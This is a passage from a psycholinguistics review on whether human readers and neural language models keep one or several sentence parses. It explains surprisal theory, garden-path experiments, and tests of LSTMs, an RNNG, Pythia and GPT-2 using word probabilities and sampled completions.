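| "The girl fed the lamb remained calm" | 3/1,024 | 3/4 |
| "The girl fed the lamb remained silent" | 1/1,024 | 1/4 |

The proof that the divergence equals surprisal has four steps.

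1. Before the new word, a structure's probability is its share of the total for everything that begins with the words so far: before(T) = P(T) ÷ P(words so far).
2. After the new word, a structure that doesn't contain it drops to 0. For one that does, P(T) is the same as before, but it is now a share of a smaller total: after(T) = P(T) ÷ P(words so far and new word).
3. Dividing the second by the first cancels P(T) and leaves P(words so far) ÷ P(words so far and new word), which is 1 ÷ P(new word | words so far). Every surviving structure therefore grows by the same factor. In the table, the factor is 256.
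4. The logarithm of that factor is the surprisal of the new word, here 8 bits. The divergence is the average of this logarithm over the surviving structures, and since it is the same for all of them, the average is 8 bits too.

The proof works for any grammar that assigns probabilities to complete structures. It requires that nothing else, such as an event outside the sentence, changes the reader's expectations at the same moment.

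The divergence is 8 bits because T includes the words still to come. If the reader's beliefs covered only the two parses of the words so far, the probability of the reduced-relative parse would rise from 1/16 to 1, and the divergence would be only 4 bits. The other 4 bits come from learning that the next word is "remained" rather than another word this parse allows. Readers of the control sentence also have to learn this, so the garden-path effect is the 4 bits from changing parses.

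Levy's account has no separate repair stage because the same update happens at every word. In the control sentence, readers also rule out the structures that "remained" contradicts and scale up the rest, by a factor of 16 instead of 256. The structure they end up with was already among the possibilities, so they don't have to find a wrong link, undo it and build a new one. Levy also uses the proof to answer the objection that predicting every upcoming word would waste effort. On this account, the weights readers already have on the parses imply how likely each word is, so they don't calculate predictions separately.

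### What surprisal theory leaves open

Researchers call the shared proposal surprisal theory. In *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026) place it at what the vision scientist David Marr called the computational level. A theory at this level specifies what a system computes, but not the steps it takes or how the brain carries them out. Surprisal theory relates a word's probability to its reading time, and it doesn't require readers to have every parse in mind.

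Hale described the parser as totally parallel and explained garden paths without reanalysis. Levy accepted that nobody could list all the complete structures, since there are usually infinitely many. He suggested that readers have something like a parser's table, from which the probabilities follow.

A reviewer of Levy's paper asked why a large change in a probability should take more work than a small one, since a computer overwrites 0.001 with 0.9 as easily as it overwrites 0.5 with 0.6. Levy answered that the brain probably represents these probabilities as levels of activation, and that a larger physical change plausibly uses more resources. The proof that the divergence equals surprisal doesn't establish this claim about the brain. Without the claim, or something like it, the divergence is only another way of writing surprisal and doesn't explain why surprising words take longer to read.

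Levy also considered readers who keep several parses but not all of them. The divergence then no longer equals surprisal exactly, though Levy expected it to come close, because in typical sentences a few parses have most of the probability. In garden-path sentences, however, the correct parse has very little probability before the disambiguating word. If the reader has dropped that parse, the word's probability is averaged over only the remaining parses and can be 0, which makes its surprisal infinite. Maina-Kilaas and Levy (2026), in *Algorithmic Consequences of Particle Filters for Sentence Processing*, prove that keeping a limited random sample of parses makes garden-path effects larger on average.

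### What surprisal theory commits itself to

One testable prediction of surprisal theory is that reading time rises in proportion to surprisal, so the effect of a change in probability depends on the ratio between the two values, not the difference. A fall from 1 to 0.5 should slow a reader as much as a fall from 0.1 to 0.05, because each adds one bit of surprisal. In the leading models of eye movements when Levy was writing, the effect depended on the difference. Levy cites a 1996 study by Keith Rayner and Arnold Well in which similar differences in probability affected reading more among improbable words, as expected if the relationship is logarithmic.

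The traditional way of measuring a word's predictability can't test this for very unlikely words. Researchers ask people to guess the next word and count how many give each answer. With a hundred people, a word that has a probability of 1 in 10,000 will almost certainly score zero. These unlikely words matter most on a logarithmic scale, which is one reason researchers turned to language models for their estimates.

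Levy's theory also predicts that each bit of surprisal adds the same amount of reading time wherever it occurs. A grammar may have thousands of probabilities, but the theory of reading has only one free parameter, the time per bit. The rate estimated from filler sentences should therefore hold at the disambiguating word of a garden-path sentence. In what Timkey, Dillon and Linzen call the strong version of the theory, surprisal accounts for all difficulty, whether from ambiguity, complex grammar or rare words.

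Under the strong version of surprisal theory, a slowdown can be larger than predicted only if readers found the words less probable than the estimates suggest. Suppose that each bit of surprisal adds 5 milliseconds in ordinary sentences. The slowdown of more than 300 milliseconds that Huang and colleagues measured for MV/RR sentences would then require a garden-path effect of at least 60 bits. By the formula above, readers would have had to give the correct parse a weight of no more than 1 in 2⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion, just before "remained". Under a theory like Jurafsky's, the same 300 milliseconds could come from reanalysis, which can take any amount of time.

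## Which human experiments can separate the two views

Both views predict that readers slow down at "remained", so a slowdown alone doesn't show how many parses a reader had. The size of the slowdown, or how it varies from trial to trial, might show this.

### One word, two parses

An example with probabilities from Maina-Kilaas and Levy shows how much the size of the effect can differ. There are only two parses, and the disambiguating word has a probability of 0.004 under the wrong one and 0.5 under the right one. In the ambiguous context, the wrong parse has a weight of 0.8 and the right one 0.2. The control context reverses these weights, so it favours the right parse without ruling out the wrong one.

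A reader who keeps both parses averages the word's probability over them:

ambiguous context: (0.8 × 0.004) + (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.1032, or 3.3 bits

control context: (0.2 × 0.004) + (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.4008, or 1.3 bits

The garden-path effect is the difference, 2.0 bits.

For a reader who keeps one parse, the word has a surprisal of 8.0 bits if that parse is wrong and 1.0 bit if it is right. If the reader picks a parse at random according to the weights, the average surprisal is (0.8 × 8.0) + (0.2 × 1.0) = 6.6 bits in the ambiguous context and 2.4 bits in the control. If the reader always keeps the more likely parse, the surprisal is 8.0 bits in the ambiguous context, where that parse is wrong, and 1.0 bit in the control, where it is right.

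| What the reader keeps | Ambiguous context | Control context | Garden-path effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parses, weighted | 3.3 bits | 1.3 bits | 2.0 bits |
| One parse, picked at random by weight | 6.6 bits on average | 2.4 bits on average | 4.2 bits on average |
| Only the likelier parse | 8.0 bits | 1.0 bit | 7.0 bits |

All three effects are positive, so their direction can't separate the two views. The effect is smallest for the reader who keeps both parses because a weight of 0.2 on the right parse is enough to give the word a probability of about 0.1.

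To use the size of the effect as evidence, an experimenter has to know how much weight readers gave each parse and how many milliseconds each bit adds. A reader who keeps both parses also shows an effect of 4.2 bits if the wrong parse has a weight of 0.964 in the ambiguous context instead of 0.8. If the rate per bit can take any value, 2.0 bits at 3.5 times the rate produce the same slowdown as 7.0 bits. Experimenters can estimate the rate for surprisal theory from filler sentences, but a serial theory allows any amount of added time for reanalysis.

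The variation between trials is more informative. The reader who picks at random has a surprisal of 8.0 bits on four in five ambiguous trials and 1.0 bit on the rest, while the other two have the same surprisal every time. Gibson and Pearlmutter (2000) suggested in *Distinguishing Serial and Parallel Parsing* that researchers look at the whole distribution of reading times at the disambiguating words. If readers reanalyse on some trials and not on others, the times should fall into two groups. Gibson (2004) listed this two-peaked pattern as an untested prediction in an MIT lecture, *Language comprehension*.

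The two groups of trials would be hard to see. The sum of two bell curves of the same width has a single peak unless their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. *In Defense of Competition During Syntactic Ambiguity Resolution* (Vosse and Kempen, 2008) gives standard deviations of 152 and 179 milliseconds for readers' first pass over a single verb in two eye-tracking experiments. Reanalysis would have to add more than 300 milliseconds on that verb to produce a second peak. Main-verb/reduced-relative (MV/RR) sentences are the best candidates because their average slowdown over three words is already that large, and if only some trials contribute to it, the slowdown in those trials must be larger than the average.

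Two peaks would show that readers lacked the right parse on some trials, but not that they had only one parse, because a limited parallel parser can also lose the right parse on some trials and keep it on others.

### How each theory can imitate the other

Lewis debated the question with Gibson and Pearlmutter in the same issue of a journal in 2000. Lewis considered four versions of serial and parallel parsing and concluded that the two probably can't be tested as broad classes. An experiment can only count against a particular version, and a closely related version can usually explain the result.

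| Version | Finding that counts against it | Change that rescues it |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel, keeps some parses without ranking them | Readers slow down when an easy ambiguity turns out the less expected way | Rank the parses |
| Parallel, ranks the parses it keeps | "Have the soldiers marched to the barracks" is easier to recover from before "would you" than before "tomorrow" | Add reanalysis |
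| Serial, always makes the same choice | Readers have trouble with "the report that the dictator bombed" before anything rules out their preferred parse | Let the choice vary by chance |
| Serial, choice varies by chance | None that Lewis accepted | None needed |

The two views have become more alike over the course of the debate. In the versions that are still viable, the parallel parser ranks its parses and can reanalyse, while the serial parser considers different parses on different occasions. Both versions predict that readers will slow down more when the correct parse is less likely, and that they will sometimes fail to find it.

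Gibson and Pearlmutter rejected two of Lewis's arguments against parallel parsing. One was that a parse should be equally available to a ranked parser whichever words call for it. They replied that this doesn't follow for every ranked model. Lewis's objection, as he stated it, applies to models that rank parses using only the ambiguous words and what came before them. A parser that also lets the disambiguating words change the ranking could recover the right parse more easily when those words are "would you" than when the disambiguating word is "tomorrow".

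They also denied that parallel models must predict slower reading where there are more parses. A parser like Hale's, which stores parts common to several parses only once, may do little extra work.

The serial view's most distinctive prediction is that ambiguity can speed readers up. In the race model, the reader moves on as soon as one parse is ready. Suppose that each of two parses takes either 200 or 300 milliseconds to build, with equal chances. Building one particular parse then takes 250 milliseconds on average. If the reader can use whichever parse is ready first, the wait is 300 milliseconds only when both are slow, which happens a quarter of the time, so the average falls to 225. In the 2004 lecture, Gibson reported that people generally read an ambiguous stretch at least as fast as an unambiguous one. He tentatively concluded that this favours a serial parser that chooses at random.

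Lewis had already described how a parallel parser could produce the same result if the reader's eyes moved on when the fastest parse was ready and the parser finished the slower ones in the background. He doubted that this would work for long, because a slower parse would fall further behind with every word, especially if another ambiguity followed. But with a single ambiguity between two fairly easy parses, the slower one might catch up in time. He therefore wanted experiments on sentences that combine several ambiguities, like the eight-way example about Mary and the students.

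Both papers argued that strong garden paths rule out a parser that always keeps every parse. Hale's paper, a year later, explained why such a parser would slow down, which weakens the argument, though it still has some force for sentences that readers fail to understand at all. A very low weight on the correct parse explains why a word is surprising, but a reader who has kept that parse should still end up with it.

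### Looking for a second parse before readers need it

Every test at the disambiguating word is limited because a serial reader may be building the second parse at that moment. Pearlmutter and Mendelsohn therefore tested readers earlier in the sentence, while the preferred parse still fitted. If a property of the other parse affects reading there, readers must have already built that parse.

Their first experiment established which parse readers prefer after "The report that the dictator described". The clause starting with "that" can give the content of the report, as in "The report that the dictator described the country was not evaluated", or identify which report is meant, as in "The report that the dictator described was not evaluated". The first sentence was little or no harder to read than unambiguous controls, but the second was significantly harder. Readers therefore expected the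 clause to give the content.

In the second experiment, every sentence turned out the way readers expected. The researchers changed only how plausible the other parse was, by replacing "described" with "bombed". People rated the plausibility of the four possible events from 1 to 7, and Gibson's lecture gives the averages.

| | "described" | "bombed" |
|---|---|---|
| The dictator … the country (preferred parse) | 5.7 | 5.8 |
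| The dictator … the report (other parse) | 5.4 | 2.6 |

The preferred parse was about equally plausible with either verb, which suggests that the extra difficulty at "bombed", compared with a control that began "The report showing that the dictator", came from the other parse. But this difficulty can still be explained under the race model if it came from the trials on which that other parse won.

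Pearlmutter and Mendelsohn tried to close this gap by comparing nouns. They gave people openings such as "The report that" to complete, and counted how often the completion gave the content of the report. Call this percentage *x*. A serial reader who goes by these preferences should choose the "which report" parse more often after nouns with a low *x*. Two effects should then be larger for those nouns: the difficulty at "bombed" and the difficulty when the sentence turns out to give the content after all. These are the lines that fitted the results:

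difficulty at the disambiguating words = 43 − 0.73*x* milliseconds

difficulty at "bombed" = 40 − 0.32*x* milliseconds

The first relationship was statistically reliable and explained 23% of the variation. The second explained 1.5% and could easily have arisen by chance. Pearlmutter and Mendelsohn concluded that the "which report" parse was present regardless of the noun, and Gibson and Pearlmutter agreed that a serial parser choosing at random couldn't explain this.

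The missing correlation is weak evidence for that conclusion. The second line slopes in the direction the serial theory predicts, a little less than half as steeply as the first, and the data are too noisy to show whether the slope is real. A parallel parser may also predict a relationship. If it weights each parse by its probability, an implausible parse should cause more trouble when it has more weight.

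Lewis showed that a serial parser could produce both results. Suppose readers take the clause as giving the content on 60% of trials and as identifying the report on 40%, whatever the noun. Difficulty at "bombed" should then not depend on the noun. Difficulty at the disambiguating words still could, because on the 40% of trials that need reanalysis, readers may find the "content" structure easier to build after a noun that often occurs with it. In the 2004 lecture, Gibson also accepted that the argument rested on a null result, and added that nobody had specified the parallel model it was supposed to support.

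### Sentences that stay ambiguous

Another kind of experiment uses sentences whose ambiguity is never resolved. *Adjunct attachment is not a form of lexical ambiguity resolution* (Traxler, Pickering and Clifton, 1998) recorded readers' eye movements on sentences like "The steak with the sauce that was tasty didn't win a prize", where either the steak or the sauce can be tasty. Replacing "tasty" with "tough" means the clause has to describe the steak, and replacing it with "runny" means the clause has to describe the sauce. People read the ambiguous version fastest, which researchers call the ambiguity advantage.

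In these sentences, "that was" introduced the ambiguity before the adjective resolved it, so a brief competition between the parses might have ended before readers reached the adjective. *Evidence against competition during syntactic ambiguity resolution* (van Gompel, Pickering and colleagues, 2005) avoided this problem by using sentences in which the same word introduced and resolved the ambiguity. One sentence contained the phrase "the bodyguard of the governor retiring after the troubles", where either man could be retiring. In two other versions, one of the nouns was "province", so only the man could be retiring. The table gives average reading times in milliseconds, including rereading.

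| Version | Who is retiring | "retiring" | "after the troubles" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the bodyguard of the governor | Either man | 542 | 797 | 1,339 |
| the governor of the province | The governor (first noun) | 601 | 899 | 1,500 |
| the province of the governor | The governor (second noun) | 578 | 880 | 1,458 |

People read the ambiguous version 161 and 119 milliseconds faster than the other two. The race model explains this well. The researchers chose sentences in which readers had no strong preference for either noun, so each parse should win about half the time. In the ambiguous version, both parses make sense, so nobody has to reanalyse. In the other two, readers attach "retiring" to a province about half the time and must reanalyse. If those trials account for the whole difference, each reanalysis takes roughly 240 to 320 milliseconds.

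Competition models seem to predict the reverse, since the two parses are most evenly matched in the ambiguous version.

In surprisal theory, readers also keep several parses, but the theory predicts an ambiguity advantage, as Levy pointed out. The parses don't compete, because each one adds to the probability of the next word. Suppose that "retiring" has a probability of 1/64 when it describes a man and practically 0 when it describes a province, and that each attachment has a weight of ½. The total probability of "retiring" is then about 1/128 if one noun refers to a man and the other to a province, but 1/64 if both refer to men, so the theory predicts that the word is easier to read in the ambiguous sentence.

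ambiguous version: (½ × 1/64) + (½ × 1/64) = 1/64, or 6 bits

either "province" version: (½ × 1/64) + (½ × 0) = 1/128, or 7 bits

The word is one bit less surprising in the ambiguous version because it fits both parses. The ambiguity advantage is therefore evidence against competition between parses, but not against keeping several parses.

The size of the advantage is harder for surprisal theory to explain. At the 5 milliseconds per bit assumed earlier, one bit would save 5 milliseconds, but the observed savings were 119 and 161 milliseconds. The comparison is rough because these totals cover four words and include rereading. Still, the gap is large, and surprisal theory also underpredicts the effect in garden-path sentences.

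Supporters of competition have replied that their models don't make the prediction that van Gompel and colleagues tested. Green and Mitchell (2006), in *Absence of real evidence against competition during syntactic ambiguity resolution*, simulated one of the leading competition models in detail and found that it behaved very differently from how critics had claimed. According to Vosse and Kempen, balanced parses reliably took longer in these simulations only if neither parse was ahead when the new word arrived.

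In the simple competition model described earlier, a head start for one parse can make ambiguous sentences faster to process, on average, than disambiguated ones. Suppose that one parse leads by 0.8 to 0.2 when the reader reaches the verb, and that the leading parse is correct half the time. A verb that fits both parses leaves these activations unchanged, and the leader passes the threshold of 0.9 in two cycles. Now suppose that the verb favours one parse by 6 to 1, and that the model multiplies the activations accordingly. If the verb favours the leader, the leader passes the threshold immediately. If it favours the other parse, that parse moves ahead by only 0.6 to 0.4 and needs seven cycles to pass the threshold. The disambiguated sentences therefore take 3.5 cycles on average, compared with two for the ambiguous one. With other numbers this advantage can disappear, so the ambiguity advantage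 rules out some competition models but not others.

Vosse and Kempen defended competition in another way. The usual models combine evidence from grammar and meaning into a single score for each parse. In their model, separate processes work out the grammar and the meaning, and whichever finishes first passes its result to the other. If the meaning process finishes first, its result is that the governor is retiring, which the grammar process can always accommodate. If the grammar process finishes first, it may have attached "retiring" to the province, and then it has to reanalyse. Each process could use competition to reach its own decision, and the model would still produce an ambiguity advantage, but it does so by using commitment and reanalysis, which come from the serial theories.

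A more basic objection is that readers may not have chosen a parse at all. Swets and colleagues (2008) tested this in *Underspecification of syntactic ambiguities* with sentences such as "The maid of the princess who scratched herself in public was terribly humiliated". Readers who expected superficial questions afterwards read the ambiguous sentences faster than the unambiguous ones, but this advantage disappeared among readers who expected questions about who had done the scratching. Swets and colleagues concluded that readers save time by leaving the attachment open when they don't expect to be asked about it. Such readers have a single incomplete structure rather than one or several complete parses.

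Logačev's doctoral dissertation compared the race model with the idea that readers leave attachments open on purpose. One experiment, on German relative clauses, measured how accuracy changed with the time people had to respond. The results supported the race model and counted against the other explanation. But a further experiment found that readers treated ambiguities differently depending on the task, which the race model doesn't allow. Logačev rejected both explanations and proposed a model with several channels working at once. If the task can change how people handle an ambiguity, there may be no fixed number of parses for an experiment to find, and an experiment with easy questions may not show what readers do when they need to be certain.

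### Tests on ordinary text

Researchers can also build parsers that differ only in how many parses they keep, and see which one best predicts how people read or listen to ordinary language. This avoids relying on a few odd sentences. But ordinary text contains few of the ambiguities on which the theories disagree most.

Boston, Hale and colleagues (2011), in *Parallel processing and sentence comprehension difficulty*, used eye movements from 222 people reading 144 everyday German sentences. Their parser links each word to the word it depends on. It scores an analysis by multiplying the probabilities of the decisions that led to it, which it learned from German newspaper text. After each word it keeps only the best *k* analyses, and the researchers ran it with seven values of *k* from 1 to 100. (This number is the beam width.)

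Each run gave two measures of difficulty. The first was surprisal, calculated only from the analyses the parser had kept. The second was retrieval time, an estimate of how long it takes to recall an earlier word to link a new word to it. Retrieval time is longer if the earlier word is further back or if similar words have appeared since.

Surprisal predicted every measure of eye movements, even when the parser kept a single analysis. Retrieval time failed with a single analysis, because longer predicted retrieval times went with shorter fixations. It began to work as the parser kept more analyses, but predicted all the measures only with a beam width above 30. A serial parser is therefore enough if difficulty comes from surprisal, but not if it comes from retrieving words from memory.

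The retrieval result could have an explanation unrelated to how people parse. For each word, Boston and colleagues used the longest retrieval time among the analyses the parser had kept. This number cannot fall as the parser keeps more analyses, so widening the beam also changes the measure. They also included only words for which the parser predicted a retrieval, so the results for different beam widths came from different sets of words, with 668 at a width of 1 and 841 at widths of 6 or more. They saw an important role for ranked parallel parsing in their results, but said they had not resolved whether people follow one path or several.

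*Multipath parsing in the brain* (Franzluebbers, Dunagan and colleagues, 2024) drew a firmer conclusion from existing brain recordings. A scanner had tracked changes in blood oxygen across the brains of 49 English speakers and 35 Chinese speakers as they listened to a roughly 90-minute audiobook of *The Little Prince*. The researchers built a parser on BLOOM, an open multilingual language model, and used it to calculate surprisal for every word, first from the single best analysis and then from the best five.

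They left out the probability of the word itself, so their measure reflects only the choice between analyses. If the two best analyses have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, a parser that counts only the best one has a surprisal of −log₂ 0.55 = 0.86 bits, while a parser that counts both has a surprisal of 0, because their probabilities sum to 1. The researchers stopped at five analyses because, with enough of them, the measure would be 0 for every word.

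For each point in the brain, they tested how much each version of surprisal improved a prediction of the recorded signal. The prediction already accounted for the timing, pitch, loudness and frequency of the words. Wherever the two versions differed significantly, the five-path version did better. In both languages, these areas included the superior temporal gyrus, a strip along the upper side of the temporal lobe, in both halves of the brain. The researchers concluded that people follow more than one path.

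Several choices in the analysis make this less decisive. Franzluebbers and colleagues used the parser from the stage of training at which its surprisal best fitted the brain recordings, rather than the most accurate version, and acknowledged that the English results in particular depended on careful selection. They counted a difference as significant if it reached p < 0.001 across at least 15 neighbouring points, without correcting for the number of points tested.

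The one-path parser was also not strictly serial, because it kept every analysis in the background and chose the best one again after each word, so a discarded parse could return. The researchers note that this has much the same effect as backtracking. In the five-path version, many of the paths lead to similar structures, so the parser may have fewer than five real alternatives.

The comparison also tests something slightly different from the number of parses people keep. The one-path measure is high wherever the best analysis is uncertain, while the five-path measure is high only where the best five together leave something out. The better fit of the five-path measure may mean that listeners have little difficulty when two analyses are equally likely. This could be because they keep both, but also because they pick one quickly and seldom have to change it, as in the race model.

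### How far the question is settled

The experiments have ruled out the simplest theories on both sides. Readers don't treat several parses equally, since they have more trouble when the less expected parse turns out to be correct. They also don't always build the same first parse and ignore the rest, since an implausible alternative can slow them down while the preferred parse still fits. And having two parses to choose between doesn't by itself slow them down.

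Nobody has shown whether an individual reader has two parses in mind at the same time, and averages over many readers can't show it. Wagers and Dillon report that current theories of reanalysis usually allow for "at least mild parallelism", in which more than one parse can influence the reader's decisions. Surprisal theories imply that readers consider many more parses, and researchers disagree about whether this is compatible with the limits of working memory.

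Much of the remaining disagreement is about how many parses readers keep, and how often the correct one is missing when they need it. Researchers can investigate this by lengthening the ambiguous stretch, which gives a parser that keeps a limited number of parses more chances to lose the correct one. They can also cap the number of parses a neural parser keeps and compare the size of its garden-path effects with people's.

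## What word probabilities and sampled completions show about language models

Researchers have used both word probabilities and sampled completions to argue that language models keep several parses, but that phrase can mean three different things:

1. After an ambiguous stretch, the model's output gives probability to continuations of each parse.
2. Each parse has its own representation in the model's internal numbers.
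3. Those representations produce the output probabilities.

A program that only counted which words follow which in a large body of text could continue "The girl fed the lamb" in both ways without representing any parse. A network could also contain a separate pattern for each parse without those patterns affecting the next word. Word probabilities and completions are therefore evidence only about the model's output. Testing whether the model represents both parses, and whether those representations affect the next word, requires looking inside it.

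Neural language models never rule out a word completely. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, note that continuations of both parses therefore always have some probability, which doesn't show that the model represents both. The test is whether "remained" is more probable after "The girl fed the lamb" than it would be if the main-verb parse were the only one.

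### Garden-path effects in four early models

*Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects* (Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues, 2019) compared four networks on sentences built like those in human experiments. Three were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process one word at a time and keep a running summary of the text. The fourth was a recurrent neural network grammar, or RNNG, which predicts the words together with an explicit tree structure and kept up to 10 parses after each word. One of the LSTMs learned from the same million words as the RNNG but without the trees, so comparing the two shows what the trees contribute.

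For the NP/Z ambiguity, the researchers wrote 32 sets of sentences like "When the dog scratched the vet with his new assistant took off the muzzle". The control had a comma after "scratched". They also wrote both versions with "struggled", which can't take an object, so a model that has learned this should show a smaller garden-path effect with that verb, or none.

For the main-verb/reduced-relative (MV/RR) ambiguity, they wrote 29 sets of sentences like "The woman brought the sandwich from the kitchen tripped on the carpet". The control used "who was brought" instead of "brought". They also replaced "brought" with "given", which can't be the main verb.

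| Model | Training text | MV/RR garden-path effect | Smaller MV/RR effect with "given"? | Smaller NP/Z effect with "struggled"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large LSTM | About 800 million words | 1.9 bits | Yes | Yes |
| Wikipedia LSTM | About 90 million words | 3.6 bits | Yes | Yes |
| RNNG | About 1 million words, with trees | 2.8 bits | Yes | No |
| Small LSTM | The same 1 million words, without trees | 0.3 bits | No | No |

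All four models showed garden-path effects in both constructions, though the small LSTM's were very small. The RNNG did much better than the LSTM that had learned from the same words, so the trees helped. But they didn't help it learn which verbs take objects, and Futrell and colleagues suggest that learning this takes far more text. (The summary table in their paper credits fewer models with using the verb cues than the text does.)

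Leaving out "who was" made "tripped" less probable even after "given", where the sentence is unambiguous. The difference was significant in every model but the small LSTM. Futrell and colleagues concluded that the networks treat a form like "given" as only a noisy cue to a relative clause. The result also means that the effect for "brought" doesn't come only from choosing the wrong parse. A better measure is how much larger the effect is for "brought" than for "given".

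### What a garden-path effect leaves open

Futrell and colleagues interpret a garden-path effect as a sign that the disambiguating word contradicted the model's expectation about the sentence's structure. That was worth establishing for networks trained without parse trees. But the two invented models of "The girl fed the lamb" both showed an effect of 4 bits, although one kept both parses and the other kept only the main-verb parse.

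The size of the MV/RR effect can't be used to rank the four networks by how many parses they kept. The RNNG is the only one for which that number is known, and its effect of 2.8 bits falls between those of the two larger LSTMs.

Part of the reason is that surprisal combines two things. Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026), in *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*, use a formula that separates them:

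surprisal = change in belief about the structure + how unpredictable the word still is given the updated beliefs

"The dog chased the cat" and "The dog chased the table" have the same structure, so "cat" and "table" should change beliefs about that structure by similar amounts. But "table" has a much higher surprisal, because dogs rarely chase tables. In the invented parallel model, 4 of the 8 bits of surprisal at "remained" come from the change in beliefs about structure, but an experimenter who sees only the total can't tell how many do.

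An unambiguous control estimates the second part, but it doesn't help if the model never had the correct parse. The surprisal of the disambiguating word then depends on how much probability the model leaves for words that don't fit its only parse, which the usual control doesn't measure.

### A test with two controls

The missing information can come from a second control, one that permits only the parse that readers prefer at first. Timkey and colleagues compare "fed" with two forms of "give" to explain the two parses, and the same verbs can serve as controls:

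- "The girl gave the lamb" permits only the main-verb parse.
- "The girl given the lamb" permits only the reduced-relative parse.

If a model keeps only the main-verb parse of "The girl fed the lamb", "remained" should be as surprising after it as after "The girl gave the lamb". If the model also gives the reduced-relative parse some weight, "remained" should be less surprising with "fed" than with "gave".

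The table applies this to the two invented models. The model with both parses gives the reduced relative a weight of 1/16. Its main-verb parse now gives "remained" a probability of 1/16,384 instead of 0, so that the model is more like a neural network. This change barely affects the result for "fed".

| Words so far | Parses they permit | Surprisal of "remained", model with both parses | Surprisal of "remained", model with only the main-verb parse |
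|---|---|---|---|
| The girl gave the lamb | Main verb | 14 bits | 8 bits |
| The girl fed the lamb | Either | 8 bits | 8 bits |
| The girl given the lamb | Reduced relative | 4 bits | 4 bits |

The usual garden-path effect compares the last two rows, and it is 4 bits for both models. The first row is what separates them.

The same numbers give an estimate of the weight on the reduced-relative parse. If the probability of "remained" after "fed" is a weighted average of its probabilities after "gave" and "given", then

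weight = (P after "fed" − P after "gave") ÷ (P after "given" − P after "gave")

For the model with both parses, the estimated weight is (1/256 − 1/16,384) ÷ (1/16 − 1/16,384), or about 0.06, close to the true weight of 1/16. For the model with one parse, the numerator is 0, so the estimated weight is 0.

The calculation assumes that swapping the verb changes only which parses are possible. "Gave" may not meet this assumption. "The girl fed the lamb" could be a complete sentence, but after "The girl gave the lamb" most people expect to hear what she gave it. "Remained" could be especially improbable there because the model gives high probability to "a" or "some". Suppose that, for this reason, the model with one parse gives "remained" a probability of 1/256 after "fed" but only 1/1,024 after "gave". The formula then gives 3/63, or about 0.05, and the model wrongly appears to have a second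 parse. "The girl took the lamb" would be a safer control, since it can be a complete sentence and "took" can't be a participle. Because the weights are small, an experimenter would also want to test many verbs, so that the effects of individual verbs average out.

The test has one advantage over experiments on people. Serial theories of reading can explain many results by assuming that readers choose different parses on different occasions. A language model normally computes the same probabilities every time it processes the same words, so an intermediate probability for a single sentence can't be an average over different choices. An average across sentences could still be intermediate if the model had only the main-verb parse for some verbs and only the reduced-relative parse for others, so the weight on each parse needs to be checked for each sentence separately.

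Hanna and Mueller built sentences of this kind, with both controls, for Pythia-70m, a small model with 70 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They adapted 24 sentences for each ambiguity. In "After the politician signed the bill", for example, they replaced "signed" with "rejected", which needs an object, or "arrived", which can't take one. They compared the probabilities of "was", which fits only the correct parse, and a comma, which suggests that "the bill" was the object. For NP/S and MV/RR, they used a full stop instead of the comma.

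In all three ambiguities, "was" had the lowest probability after the verb that permitted only the preferred parse, a higher probability after the ambiguous verb, and the highest after the verb that permitted only the correct parse. This order is expected if the output gives weight to both parses, and it is evidence against the model having only the preferred one.

The evidence has some weak points. Hanna and Mueller report averages over sentences, so the pattern may not hold for every verb. One of their NP/S controls is "The guitarist wrote the song", but "wrote" can also be followed by a clause, as in "wrote that the song was finished", so it doesn't fully exclude the correct parse. In the MV/RR sentences, "was" and the full stop both had very little probability. Most of the probability went to "to", which fits either parse, and Hanna and Mueller left these sentences out of their later analyses.

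Measuring the probability of one or two words also misses most of the ways a sentence can continue. "The guitarist knew the song" can continue with "and", "by heart" or "from the radio", and "the song" is still the object in each case. So although Pythia gave "was" more probability than a full stop in ambiguous NP/S sentences, the embedded clause may not have been the more probable reading. Hanna and Mueller tried sets of words in early runs and found no change in the results. They agree that adding up every possible continuation would be better, but it would take far too much computation.

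### Having the model finish the sentence

Sampling is a practical substitute for adding up the probabilities of every continuation. In *The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous*, Aina and Linzen (2021) had two models complete ambiguous sentence openings and counted how many completions fitted each parse. The models were the smallest version of GPT-2 and the Wikipedia LSTM that Futrell and colleagues had tested.

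To produce a completion, the model calculates the probability of every possible next word, and a program picks one at random in proportion to its probability. The program adds that word to the text and repeats until the sentence ends. Aina and Linzen collected 100 completions of each opening. For "The scientist proved the theory", GPT-2's completions included "through two experiments", which makes "the theory" the object of "proved", and "was correct", which makes it the subject of an embedded clause.

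If a parser keeps every parse and weights each by its probability, the share of its completions that fit a parse should match that parse's weight. For example, about 30 of 100 completions should fit a parse with a weight of 0.3.

The study used 20 openings each for the NP/S and NP/Z ambiguities, from the experiment by Grodner and colleagues, and 21 openings, after exclusions, for the Noun/Verb ambiguity, from Frazier and Rayner's 1987 study. In the Noun/Verb opening "Mary thinks that the pants suit", for example, "suit" can be a noun ("the pants suit is pretty") or a verb ("the pants suit me well").

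Each opening came in four versions:

| Version | NP/S example |
|---|---|
| No cue | The employees understood the contract |
| Cue before the ambiguous noun | The employees understood that the contract |
| Cue after it | The employees understood the contract would |
| Both cues | The employees understood that the contract would |

In NP/Z sentences, the earlier cue was a comma. In Noun/Verb sentences, it was usually a word like "this" or "these", since "suit" has to be a noun in "this pants suit" and a verb in "these pants suit".

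There were more than 8,000 completions for each ambiguity, too many to classify by hand, so Aina and Linzen used an automatic parser to label each word's role in the finished sentence. A completion counted as fitting the object parse if the parser labelled "contract" a direct object, and the clause parse if it labelled "contract" a subject. An extra rule corrected the parser's most common mistake, labelling a noun an object even though the verb right after it needed a subject.

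Linguists then classified 80 of GPT-2's completions for each ambiguity. They agreed with the automatic method on 99% of the NP/S completions, 95% of the NP/Z completions and 91% of the Noun/Verb completions. They judged only 61% to 66% of the completions fully grammatical, although most of the rest were clear enough to classify.

### How often each parse appeared

With no cue, both models produced completions of both parses, but in very different proportions.

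| Ambiguity | Opening | Parse counted | GPT-2 | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NP/S | The employees understood the contract | "the contract" is the subject of an embedded clause | 27% | 19% |
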